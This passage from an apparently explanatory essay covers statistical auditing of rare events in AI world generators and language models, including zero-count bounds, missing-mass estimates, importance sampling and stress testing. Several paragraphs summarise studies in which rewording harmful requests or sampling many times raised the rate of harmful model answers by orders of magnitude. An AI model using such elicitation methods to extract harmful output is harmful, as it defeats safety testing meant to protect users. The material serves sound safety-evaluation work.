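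Kaur also compared the sizes of eight test suites for language models. Seven had enough prompts to bring the limit down to 1%, and none had enough for 0.1%.

### When the detector makes mistakes

If a detector finds only a share s of fires, the chance that a random world contains a fire that the detector finds is s · p. The limit on p therefore rises to 3/(sn). For s = 90% and 1,000 kitchens, this is 0.33%.

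The auditor has to measure the detector's sensitivity, s, on worlds known to contain fires, which Kaur calls a positive control. She notes that AI laboratories routinely build such controls for their own tests but almost never report the detection rate. If the detector finds 45 of 50 planted fires, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 80%, which raises the limit to about 0.38%. The lower limit on sensitivity and the original limit each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined claim is at least 90%, not 95%.

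The planted fires may also differ from the ones the generator produces, so a detector tested on blazing pans may miss a smouldering tea towel. And no detector can find a fire that the recording doesn't contain. If half of all fires start only when the agent leaves the stove on, and the audit's script never has the agent do that, s is at most 45% and the limit is 0.67%.

False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose fires occur in 1 of 10,000 worlds, and the detector flags 90% of the worlds with a fire and 1% of those without one. In a million worlds, it will flag about 90 real fires and 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 is real. The total of 10,089 is also poor evidence that fires occur at all, because a generator with no fires would produce about 10,000 flags, give or take 100. The correction formula in the previous section doesn't solve this, because an error of just 0.02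 percentage points in the assumed false-alarm rate changes the expected number of false alarms by 200, twice the number of fires.

Reviewers therefore have to look at the flagged worlds, which is much less work than looking at a million. If they reject every flag, the auditor again has a count of zero, and s becomes the share of fires that are both flagged by the detector and recognised by the reviewers.

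### When worlds share prompts

The derivation raises 1 − p to the nth power, which is correct only if the worlds are independent. As with the pets earlier, a sample of 1,000 kitchens generated from 20 prompts might include no fires because none of those 20 prompts produces them.

The standard correction divides n by a *design effect*. With r worlds per prompt and a correlation of ρ between worlds from the same prompt,

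effective sample size = n / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

With 50 worlds per prompt and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 kitchens count as about 169 independent ones, and the limit is 1.8% instead of 0.3%. Kaur calls it a rough approximation to put this number into the formula for independent trials. A sample without fires also contains no information about how strongly fires cluster by prompt, so the auditor has to assume a value for ρ or take it from a similar event.

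A safer method treats each prompt as one trial, which is clean if none of its 50 worlds has a fire. The chance of a fire in any one world can't exceed the chance of at least one fire among the 50, so the resulting limit holds for every ρ. But it is much weaker, since the exact limit for 20 clean trials is 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same figure for one of its tests, with a warning that it guarantees nothing about unseen classes or changed conditions. With one clean world from each of 1,000 prompts, the limit returns to 0.3%.

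In language models, the probability of a rare output can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the system being tested. Rewording could change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most harmful rewording. A household generator might likewise almost never produce a fire for "a kitchen at dinner time" but often produce one for "a kitchen with dinner left on the stove".

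Repeated attempts can reveal much about the prompts in the sample. When Angell and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer to each of 313 requests, only 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random attempts per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. But those attempts provide no information about requests outside the 313. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes the related point that, in AI developers' safety reports, repeated attempts at one task cannot replace independent trials. It adds that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding rule doesn't establish that the count was zero. An audit should report the number of prompts as well as the number of worlds.

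### When the list has many situations

Suppose the designer names 40 dangerous situations before the audit, and none of them appears in 1,000 independent kitchens. The auditor can treat "any of the 40" as a single event, with an upper limit of 0.3% on its frequency. No situation can be more common than the whole group, so the same limit holds for all 40 at once.

The auditor does need a correction if some of the 40 situations appear in the sample and the claim concerns the rest. If every situation had a true rate slightly above 0.3%, about two of the 40 would be missing from the sample by chance, and a limit of 0.3% would be wrong for both. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% error by 40. Since ln(0.05/40) is about −6.7, the limit becomes 6.7/n, or 0.67%. A list of 4,000 situations would raise the limit only to 1.1%.

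A list of rare situations can't include the ones nobody thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets an upper limit on the total probability of all situations that don't appear in the sample. The next section covers this limit.

### When the prompts or the model change

The limit holds only for the model and prompt distribution that the auditor sampled. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that their estimates for rare behaviours varied substantially with both.

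The old limit still partly holds if the designer only changes how often each existing prompt occurs. If no prompt becomes more than three times as common, the overall rate of fires can at most triple, so a limit of 0.3% becomes 0.9%. No such limit holds for new prompts, because an audit that used only "a tidy kitchen" could find no fires even if every world generated from "a kitchen with a burning pan" contained one. Kaur proves more generally that when an event never appears in a sample from one distribution, this places no limit on its rate in another unless some further assumption links the two.

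The limit also stops applying when the model is updated, although the old rate may still be a reasonable guess. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast how often a new language model would misbehave by running it on past users' conversations. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation was more accurate than assuming the rate would stay the same, but it was not more accurate on average. A designer could use the old result as a guess when planning the next audit, but the audit would still be needed because the updated model could produce fires that its predecessor did not.

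### Why no sample can certify absence

Suppose one generator never makes a fire, and a second is identical except that it puts a fire in one world in a billion. A sample of 3 million worlds from the second generator has a 99.7% chance of containing no fire, so any rule that certifies the first as free of fires will almost always certify the second as well. A larger sample would separate these two, but the same problem would arise with a fire in one world in a trillion. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that an observed rate of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

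A deliberate search or importance sampling can find fires much faster than random sampling. But a failed search is evidence that the model doesn't produce fires only to the extent that the search would have found them if it did.

A designer seldom needs to show that a situation never occurs, though. To have at most a 5% chance of any fire in 10 million training worlds, the rate must be below about 1 in 200 million. Showing this by sampling would take nearly 600 million worlds without a fire, almost 60 times as many as the training run uses. Recording the 10 million training worlds and running the detector on all of them would take far less work. That check needs no extrapolation, so the detector's mistakes are the only remaining source of error.

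### Restricted generators and structural guarantees

To rule out fires in worlds that haven't been generated yet, an auditor has to know something about the generator besides its output. An auditor can do this for a *restricted generator*, such as a program that builds kitchens only from a fixed library of objects and rules. If the auditor reads the library and finds that nothing in it can burn, no combination of prompt and seed will produce a fire. A video network has no such library, and although removing videos of house fires from its training data would probably make fires rarer, the network could still learn flames from candles and fireplaces.

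A *structural guarantee* comes from a rule that applies to every world. For example, a physics engine could keep every object below its ignition temperature. A proof that the rule always holds would cover all future worlds, provided that the code implements the rule correctly and nothing outside the engine can draw a flame.

Wu and Hilton tested a weaker use of a model's internals, which gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. They tried to estimate how often small language models, with one to four layers, would output a particular word fragment. The true rates, which they measured with more than 4 billion random inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

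One method split the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The resulting estimates were better than those from plain sampling but generally worse than those from importance sampling. The artificial samples depend entirely on the independence assumption, so the estimate can be badly wrong if the two parts tend to take extreme values together.

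### Forecasting from a regular tail

The remaining option is to estimate the rate of an event missing from the sample by assuming that it follows the pattern of less rare events. Suppose an auditor gives every kitchen a heat score, and a fire starts at a score of 100. Of 1,000 kitchens, 100 score above 40, ten above 50 and one above 60, and none comes close to 100. The number of kitchens above a given score falls tenfold with every 10 points, so if this pattern continues, one kitchen in 10 million will reach 100.

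*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes when such patterns are likely to hold. Its estimates rest on little data because, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains, only a small number of the most extreme observations are relevant. If kitchens beyond a score of 60 became ten times rarer with every 12 points instead of every 10, fires would occur in about one kitchen in 2 million, nearly five times as often as with the 10-point rate.

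Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict when a language model would give dangerous answers. For each query, they computed the probability p that the model would produce a particular harmful output, which can be above zero even if no sampled answer is harmful. They converted it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and wrote S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. Their method assumes that, for the highest scores,

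ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting S to 1/n then gives a forecast of the highest score among n queries.

The main test used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one in 72% of cases, and in 86% of cases when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

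Jones and colleagues drew the sample and the later queries from the same distribution. They warn that a result based on ten scores is sensitive to chance, and that a small sample may not reach the part of the tail where the linear relationship holds.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail on more natural data. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

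Schwarzer and Niekum also built a case closer to generated worlds, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% are full of them. A sample of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of containing no trap-filled layout, while a set of 1,920 contains about three on average. When the sample contains none, a line fitted to the agent's worst results on ordinary layouts is little help in predicting its results among traps. Schwarzer and Niekum chose these numbers so that the forecast would usually fail, but a model that generates household scenes could easily produce a rare kind of kitchen too.

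Angell and colleagues had more success with 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst case among the rest. However, they split the requests at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same question, and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

Nobody appears to have published such a forecast for a world generator. To make one, the auditor would need a score that rises steadily as a world gets closer to a fire. In a world made of code, this could be the temperature of the hottest towel. A video generator has no recorded temperatures, and it doesn't provide the probability of a fire the way a language model provides the probability of a word. The score would have to come from a judge or from many seeds per prompt.

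That score would also have to reflect every important way a fire can start. A score based on towels near burners doesn't measure the risk from a fridge with an electrical fault, and if faulty fridges cause most of the fires, the forecast will be far too low. The prompts and the model would have to stay the same too. An auditor can test part of this by using the first 1,000 worlds to forecast the highest score among 100,000, then generating the other 99,000 to check. A good match would support the line as far as one world in 100,000, but a type of kitchen that occurs once in a million would probably be missing from both samples.

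## How much of the generator's output has not been seen yet?

The 0.3% limit covers only kitchen fires, which the auditor thought to look for. A generator may also produce kitchens that nobody thought of, such as one with a flooded floor or a dog asleep on the hob. To allow for these, the auditor has to estimate the *missing mass*, the total probability of all world types that have not yet appeared in the sample. The auditor can estimate it from the types that appear only once.

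### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose the auditor takes one of the 1,000 invented kitchens out of the sample and asks whether its type would be new to someone who had seen only the other 999. It would be new only if no other kitchen shares its type. There are 60 such kitchens, so repeating this for every kitchen gives 60 surprises in 1,000 trials. The next kitchen should therefore be of a new type about 6% of the time:

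missing mass ≈ f₁/n = 60/1,000 = 6%

Here n is the number of kitchens and f₁ the number of *singletons*, the types that appear exactly once.

Algebra gives the same result. A type with probability p appears exactly once in n + 1 kitchens with probability (n + 1) · p(1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p(1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that the first n kitchens lack the type and the next one has it. Summing over all types shows that the expected share of singletons among n + 1 kitchens equals the expected missing mass after n, an identity that *Forking* (2026) uses for language-model text. Using it doesn't require knowing how many types exist or how common they are.

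Alan Turing devised the estimate while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good later forgot the details.

The estimate requires the kitchens to be independent. If the auditor uses 20 prompts with 50 seeds each, a type that occurs under only one prompt may appear a dozen times and so not count as a singleton. The estimate could then be close to zero even though a new prompt would bring many new types. Chang and colleagues may have met a similar problem with words in tweets. For each of two celebrities, they split the tweets randomly into halves and used one half to estimate how often the other would contain a new word. New words were more common than estimated, possibly because some topics come up in only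 one tweet. With many seeds per prompt, an auditor can instead set aside one prompt at a time and count how many of its kitchens belong to types found under no other prompt.

### The margin of error

If f₂ is the number of types that appear exactly twice, an approximate 95% interval for the missing mass is

f₁/n ± 1.96 · √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n

With 60 singletons and 30 types seen twice, this interval runs from 3.9% to 8.1%. In simulations, Chang and colleagues got good results by using this interval when the square root is at least 2 (here it is about 11) and a Poisson-based interval when it is smaller.

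The interval is an approximation that can fail for some distributions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a much wider interval that is guaranteed to hold for all of them. For 1,000 kitchens, it allows an error of 16 percentage points either way, so the guaranteed upper limit on the missing mass is 22%. For 100,000 kitchens, the allowed error would be 1.6 points.

Small samples are a problem for either method. In one example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers fall into six groups, three of them singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 3/15, or 20%. One more singleton would raise the estimate to 27%, and one fewer would lower it to 13%.

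Their correction pulls the estimate towards 50%, more strongly when singletons make up more of the observed probability. At the settings they used, it would raise the kitchen estimate from 6% to at most 6.4%. In 144 tests on artificial data, it made little difference on average to estimates of the missing mass or to forecasts of how many new types would appear. An auditor can therefore keep the simple formula, but should publish the interval with the estimate.

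### How many types are missing?

*Chao's lower bound* uses the same two counts to estimate the smallest number of types consistent with the sample. If S is the number of types seen so far,

minimum number of types ≈ S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 180 + 60² / (2 × 30) = 240

To see where this comes from, suppose that every rare type appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. Such a type is absent with probability e^(−λ), appears once with probability λe^(−λ), and appears twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. The ratio of types seen twice to types seen once should then be λ/2. Here it is 30/60, so λ = 1, and there should be as many absent types as types seen once. That adds 60 types to the 180. If some rare types are rarer than others, the rarest are the most likely to be absent, and the true number is higher.

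Another formula, which *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) attributes to Darroch and Ratcliff, divides the number of observed types by the share of the probability they cover. It gives 180/0.94, or about 191. The formula assumes unseen types are as common, on average, as the ones already found. They are probably much rarer, so 191 is likely too low.

No formula can give a corresponding upper limit without further assumptions. If each unseen type were replaced with a million types, each a million times less likely, the missing mass would stay the same, and a sample of 1,000 kitchens would almost certainly still contain none of them. The unseen 6% could therefore consist of 60 types or many millions. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) uses a milder version of this argument, splitting every type in two, to prove limits on how well any method can do.

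An unseen type of world could be dangerous, but the missing mass estimate only adds up probabilities, so a kitchen with a gas leak counts the same as an equally rare one with an unusual clock. In a training run of 10 million worlds, a missing mass of 6% means about 600,000 worlds of types the auditor has never seen. Reducing it to 0.1% would still leave about 10,000.

Rare types may also matter as much as common ones, or more. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collected short instructions that improve a language model's answers and measured the benefit of each. On four of five benchmarks, instructions found only once helped more than those found at least three times. The study looked at instructions rather than worlds, but an auditor has the same reason not to dismiss types that the sample missed.

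### Forecasting new types

A designer may want to know how many new types another batch of kitchens would reveal. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) traces this question to work on species trapping in the 1940s, when Fisher and colleagues estimated how many new species another two years of trapping would yield. In 1956 Good and Toulmin proposed a formula. If the new batch is t times the size of the first, and f_k is the number of types that appeared exactly k times,

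expected new types ≈ t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − t⁴·f₄ + …

The first term assumes that the missing mass stays at 6% and that no new type appears twice. The later terms correct for new types running out and repeating.

Suppose that 20 kitchen types appeared three times, 14 four times, 10 five times and the other 46 more often. For 100 more kitchens, t is 0.1 and the forecast is 6 − 0.3 + 0.02, or about 5.7 new types. For 500 more, it is about 24. For 1,000 more, t is 1, so each type that appeared an odd number of times adds 1 to the forecast and each type that appeared an even number of times subtracts 1. If 22 of the 46 most common types appeared an odd number of times, the forecast is 44.

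When the new kitchens would more than double the sample, the powers of t grow instead of shrinking. For 2,000 more kitchens, t is 2, and a single type that appeared 30 times contributes −2³⁰, or about minus a billion new types, to the estimate. If it had appeared 31 times, it would contribute about plus two billion. These terms cancel on average over many samples, but an auditor has only one sample. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) explains that the coefficients grow exponentially, so the variance has no upper limit. Up to a doubling, the formula's worst-case error is within a factor of two of the best possible, according to *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*.

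Smoothed versions give less weight to the later terms. *UCS* (2026), which uses such a forecast to choose varied examples for a language model's prompt, also ignores groups that appear more than 20 times. Smoothing introduces some bias but extends the forecast's range to about log n times the sample size, n. *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) reports that no method can reliably go further in general. For a sample of 1,000 kitchens, the limit is about 7 times the sample size, but a training run of 10 million worlds is 10,000 times the sample size.

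The forecast also assumes that the generator stays the same. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that retrain on their own checked output, notes that the formula no longer applies directly once retraining changes the generator. An update to a world generator would have the same effect.

### The birthday test

In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. In general, a sample of about √N items drawn from N equally likely ones has a good chance of containing a duplicate. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, turned this around to estimate a generator's *support*, the number of different things it can produce:

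1. Generate a sample of s images.
2. Have software pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new samples. If about half of them contain a duplicate, the support is roughly s².

They applied it to generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a leading kind of image generator. Two GANs trained on over 200,000 photographs of celebrities produced near-duplicates in about half of batches of 400, which suggests that each could produce about 160,000 different faces. A third GAN reached that rate with batches of 1,000, which suggests a million faces. The duplicated faces did not closely match any training photograph, so the GANs had not simply memorised their data.

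Squaring s magnifies any error in it. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) reports that a later version of the study put the batch sizes at 800 and 1,200, which raises the first estimate fourfold to 640,000. These results are of historical interest, since GANs work differently from Genie 3 and neither version of the study tested worlds.

The test fails when probabilities are uneven. Suppose a generator produces one particular image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. A sample of 20 has a 61% chance of containing a duplicate, and the test would then estimate a support of about 400, although the true support is enormous. Arora and Zhang accept this but reply that such unevenness is itself a fault. They found this in a GAN trained on bedroom images, where the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 images.

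Duplicates therefore show how concentrated a generator's output is, but not how many rare worlds it can make. The test is easier to interpret when the set of possible outputs is known. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) applies it to programs that should pick solutions to a logical formula with equal probability, and treats too many or too few repeats as a sign of bias. An auditor could do the same with a code-based generator that should choose equally among 10,000 room layouts. A sample of 1,000 should contain about 50 matching pairs.

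### Types with too few examples

A type that appears once has been seen, but one example is too few to measure how often its walls fail. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the missing mass to cover such types. For a threshold τ, the extended measure is the total probability of all types with fewer than τ examples, which equals the missing mass when τ = 1.

Pal and colleagues measured the blind-spot mass of data from wearable motion sensors, which a model uses to recognise activities such as climbing stairs, and of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. With τ = 5, it was about 95% in both. They take the match as evidence of a general problem, but it is weak evidence because they chose how finely to divide each dataset, and finer division can raise the figure. In another set of sensor data, they show that it rises when activities are divided further, from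 14 types into 44 and then 78.

They also calculated these figures by treating each type's share of the sample as its true probability. Types that never appeared then count as zero, so the measure leaves out the missing mass that it was meant to extend. Good and Turing's method avoids this, because it estimates the total probability of types that appeared r times as (r + 1) · f₍ᵣ₊₁₎ / n. Here are both calculations for the kitchens, with τ = 5:

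| Times a type appeared | Share of the sample | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Total | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Nearly 29% of future kitchens would belong to types with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues suggest giving dangerous types extra weight in the total. That works only for types the auditor has seen at least once, because nobody can assign a danger rating to an unseen type.

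### The auditor decides what counts as new

Good and Turing's method was made for things like words and species, which usually have agreed boundaries, but the types of kitchen depend on the auditor's merging threshold. A kitchen that is alone in its cluster stays alone if the clusters are divided further, so finer types can only add singletons. The estimated missing mass ranges from zero, when all kitchens are one type, to 100%, when every kitchen is its own type.

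The three merging thresholds that the auditor tried earlier on the same 1,000 kitchens give these results:

| Merging threshold | Types seen | Missing mass | 95% interval | Chao's minimum number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (strict) | 420 | 23% | 19% to 27% | 798 |
| 0.2 (the audit's choice) | 180 | 6% | 3.9% to 8.1% | 240 |
| 0.4 (loose) | 40 | 0.5% | 0% to 1.2% | 44 |

The intervals do not overlap. They account for random variation in which kitchens the generator produced, but not for the auditor's choice of threshold, which matters far more here.

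Spangher and colleagues found the same effect in real language-model output. For each of five benchmarks, they collected 180 short instructions in three runs, grouped them by word overlap, and plotted f₁/n as the sample grew. They measured overlap as the number of words two instructions share divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. When they required an overlap of at least 0.5, nearly every instruction was its own type and the curve stayed near 100%. At 0.25, the estimated total was between about 191 and 550 types. The estimates were also unstable. For one benchmark, the estimate was 337 types, but leaving out one of the three runs changed it to between 159 and 498, depending on the run, and using a stronger model to write the instructions raised it to 1,061.

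An audit should therefore report the missing mass at several thresholds, as it should the number of types. If a designer cares only about room layout, the 0.5% from the loose threshold may be the relevant figure, and 1,000 kitchens may be enough. For a robot that has to find the kettle, the relevant figure may be 23%.

Someone should also look at the singletons, since there are only 60 at the middle threshold. Broken kitchens tend to be broken in different ways, so each may form its own type. If 25 of the 60 are broken, the estimated chance that the next kitchen is both a new type and working is 3.5%. Other singletons may be ordinary kitchens that the embedding has misplaced.

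The auditor could check this directly by generating 200 more kitchens from new prompts, keeping the 180 types fixed, and counting the kitchens that lie too far from all of them. Avestimehr and colleagues point out that the share of new samples missing from a list of earlier finds is an unbiased estimate of the share of output not yet seen. The count should be about 12. If it is 40, the first sample probably had too few independent prompts, or the clusters fitted that sample too closely.

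The fresh batch can also help decide when to stop sampling. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates how fast the missing mass shrinks as a language model gives more answers to a question. For the kitchens, it shrinks by roughly 2f₂/n² per additional kitchen, or 0.6 percentage points over the next hundred. At the strict threshold, the same hundred would reduce it by about 1.4 points, but it starts at 23%.

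## How can rare worlds be searched for, and how likely are they?

Ordinary sampling finds rare worlds only as often as the generator makes them, so an auditor worried about kitchen fires may prefer to search for one deliberately. A good search might produce a fire within a few dozen attempts. But because the search changes the odds, it won't show whether the generator makes a fire in one kitchen in a thousand or one in a billion.

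In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues simulated a car crossing a junction while a second car approached from one of four directions. The first car tracked the second through a noisy sensor. They measured the true crash rates with about 770 million random simulations, which took a computer cluster three weeks. They then trained a diffusion model for each direction to generate sensor errors that would cause a crash.

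| Second car comes from | True crashes per million simulations | Draws from the diffusion model that crash |
|---|---|---|
| North | 757 | 0.5% |
| East | 92 | 1.6% |
| West | 22 | 0.9% |
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% |

The search was most successful in the direction where crashes were rarest and least successful where they were most common, so ranking the four directions by how easily the search found crashes would have put the most dangerous one last.

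### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* can turn draws from a biased search into an estimate of the true rate. The auditor draws worlds from a *proposal*, Q, which favours fires, and corrects for the bias afterwards. Let P(w) be the generator distribution, and let f(w) be 1 if world w contains a fire and 0 if not. Multiplying and dividing by Q(w) gives

fire rate = Σ P(w) · f(w) = Σ Q(w) · [P(w) / Q(w)] · f(w)

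The second sum is an average over worlds drawn from Q, so the auditor can estimate it from n such worlds:

estimated fire rate = (1/n) · Σ f(wᵢ) · P(wᵢ) / Q(wᵢ)

Each fire counts in proportion to its *weight*, P/Q, so one that the proposal makes 100 times too common counts as one hundredth of a fire.

Suppose the true rate, p, is 1 in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, the relative error is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 fires and therefore 10 million kitchens. An ideal proposal might yield a fire in 20% of draws while keeping the different kinds of fire in their original proportions. Every fire is then 20,000 times too common and has a weight of 1/20,000. The only remaining uncertainty is in the share of draws that contain a fire, which has a relative error of

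√((1 − 0.2) / (0.2n)) = 2/√n

This is 10% when n is 400. About 80 of those 400 kitchens would contain a fire, and 80/(400 × 20,000) is 1 in 100,000.

### When the proposal misses one kind of fire

Suppose that burning pans cause 4 fires per million kitchens and faulty fridges cause 6, so the total is still 1 in 100,000. The auditor thinks only of cooking and builds a proposal that produces a pan fire in 20% of kitchens and never produces a fridge fire. After 400 kitchens, the estimate will be about 4 per million, with a 95% interval from roughly 3.2 to 4.8, although the true rate is 10 per million. Generating more kitchens will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

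A proposal that occasionally makes a fridge fire is hardly better. If it makes one per 10,000 draws, each fire has a weight of 0.06, and a sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing none, which leaves the estimate at about 4 per million. In the remaining 4% of samples, a single fridge fire adds 150 per million to the estimate. The estimates average 10 per million over many repetitions, but an auditor with one sample will usually get a low estimate and a misleadingly narrow interval.

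### Where the weights come from

The auditor needs P(w)/Q(w) for every fire in the sample. Language models can supply such ratios because they give a probability for each word they write. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains how Angell and colleagues steered a copy of a model towards harmful answers, then reweighted those answers to match the original model. A closed generator such as Genie 3 returns pictures without probabilities, so it doesn't supply these ratios.

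The weights are much easier to obtain if the auditor changes only the prompts. Let q(c) be the original prompt distribution and q′(c) the new one. The model is the same in both cases, so p(w | c) cancels:

weight = q(c) · p(w | c) / (q′(c) · p(w | c)) = q(c) / q′(c)

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 mentions dinner left on the stove, and that 1% of the kitchens generated from these prompts contain a fire. These prompts then contribute one fire per 100,000 kitchens. If the auditor raises their share of the sample from 0.1% to 50%, each of their fires is given a weight of 1/500 to correct for the oversampling, and measuring their contribution to within 10% takes 20,000 kitchens instead of 10 million.

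Half of those 20,000 kitchens come from the other prompts. If none of them contains a fire, the 3/n limit for those prompts is 0.03%, 30 times the rate the auditor just measured. The auditor therefore has a precise figure for fires from unattended dinners but only a loose limit on fires from the other prompts.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* needs no weights because it approaches the rare event in stages. Take the heat score from the earlier forecasting example, in which a fire starts at 100, and choose increasing levels L₁ to L_K, with L_K = 100. Then

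P(score ≥ 100) = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) · … · P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1))

Each factor can be large enough to measure with a modest sample:

1. Generate 1,000 kitchens, and set L₁ at the score that the hottest 100 reach.
2. Discard the other 900, and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 kitchens again.
3. Make a series of small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it below L₁.
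4. Set L₂ at the score that the hottest 100 of these reach, and repeat until the level reaches 100.
5. Multiply the shares that passed each level.

If 10% of kitchens pass each of five levels, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With 20 changes per copy, this takes about 81,000 kitchens. The relative error is at best √(5 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)), or 21%. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million kitchens to match that error.

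The changes in step 3 have to preserve the generator's probabilities, or the copies will stop being a fair sample of hot kitchens. In a world made of code, the auditor can redraw one of the program's random choices at a time. With an open diffusion model, the auditor can blend the starting noise with a little fresh noise, but users of Genie 3 can't make either kind of change.

Like the earlier forecast, splitting works only for fires preceded by a high heat score. If a faulty fridge stays cool until it ignites, the first stage will probably discard it.

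### Tests on language models

These methods are easiest to judge where researchers already know the true probability. In a 2024 study of rare outputs from small language models, Wu and Hilton tested two kinds of importance sampling. Both favoured random inputs that made the model more likely to output a chosen word fragment. One method adjusted the probabilities at each input position separately, and the other took a random walk, replacing one input fragment at a time. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models responding more to combinations of words.

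They could compute the weights because they had defined the input distribution. They point out that any method for provoking bad outputs can become an estimator this way if someone can calculate the ratios.

The importance sampling methods often failed to find any input that produced the rarest outputs, and so gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody has those probabilities in a real audit. They propose a score that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability p and an estimate e, the basic formula is

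loss = ∫ₚᵉ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when e is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is about 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too low gives roughly the same loss as one that is ten times too high. When α is 2, the low estimate gives nearly five times the loss of the high one.

Parulekar and Liu then repeated the comparison with their own splitting method, which alters the model's internal state instead of its input. At α = 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models. On the two-layer model, it tied with Wu and Hilton's other method, which recombines parts of internal states. At α = 2, the recombining method beat splitting because the recombining method's errors were mostly overestimates. An auditor should therefore decide how much worse an underestimate would be than an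 overestimate before choosing an estimator.

Splitting also produced some severe underestimates. The researchers traced these to a wrong assumption about how often extreme internal states occur. All these tests used single word fragments from very small models, so they are weak evidence about how well either method would work on a world generator.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* is a method for finding failures, developed for simulators. A learner controls the disturbances, such as sensor errors or another driver's braking, while the system under test behaves as usual. A typical reward is

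reward = Σ ln(probability of each disturbance) − penalty if no failure occurs

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so with a large enough penalty, the learner does best by finding the most likely path to a failure. Suppose a fire can follow from three independent mishaps with a probability of 0.1 each, or from one freak event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The three mishaps score −6.9 and the freak event scores −11.5, so the learner does better by choosing the mishaps.

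The probability of the most likely path to a failure can understate the failure rate, because many less likely paths may lead to the same result. The most likely path to a fire might have a probability of one in a million, while 5,000 other paths, at one in a billion each, together add five in a million.

The method also needs a probability for each disturbance. In a world made of code, these can come from the program's own random choices. In Genie 3, a learner could type events such as "a towel falls on the hob", but the auditor would have to decide how likely each event is. Wang and colleagues add that such learners often need a lot of data or many simulation runs.

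### Searching the noise of a video model

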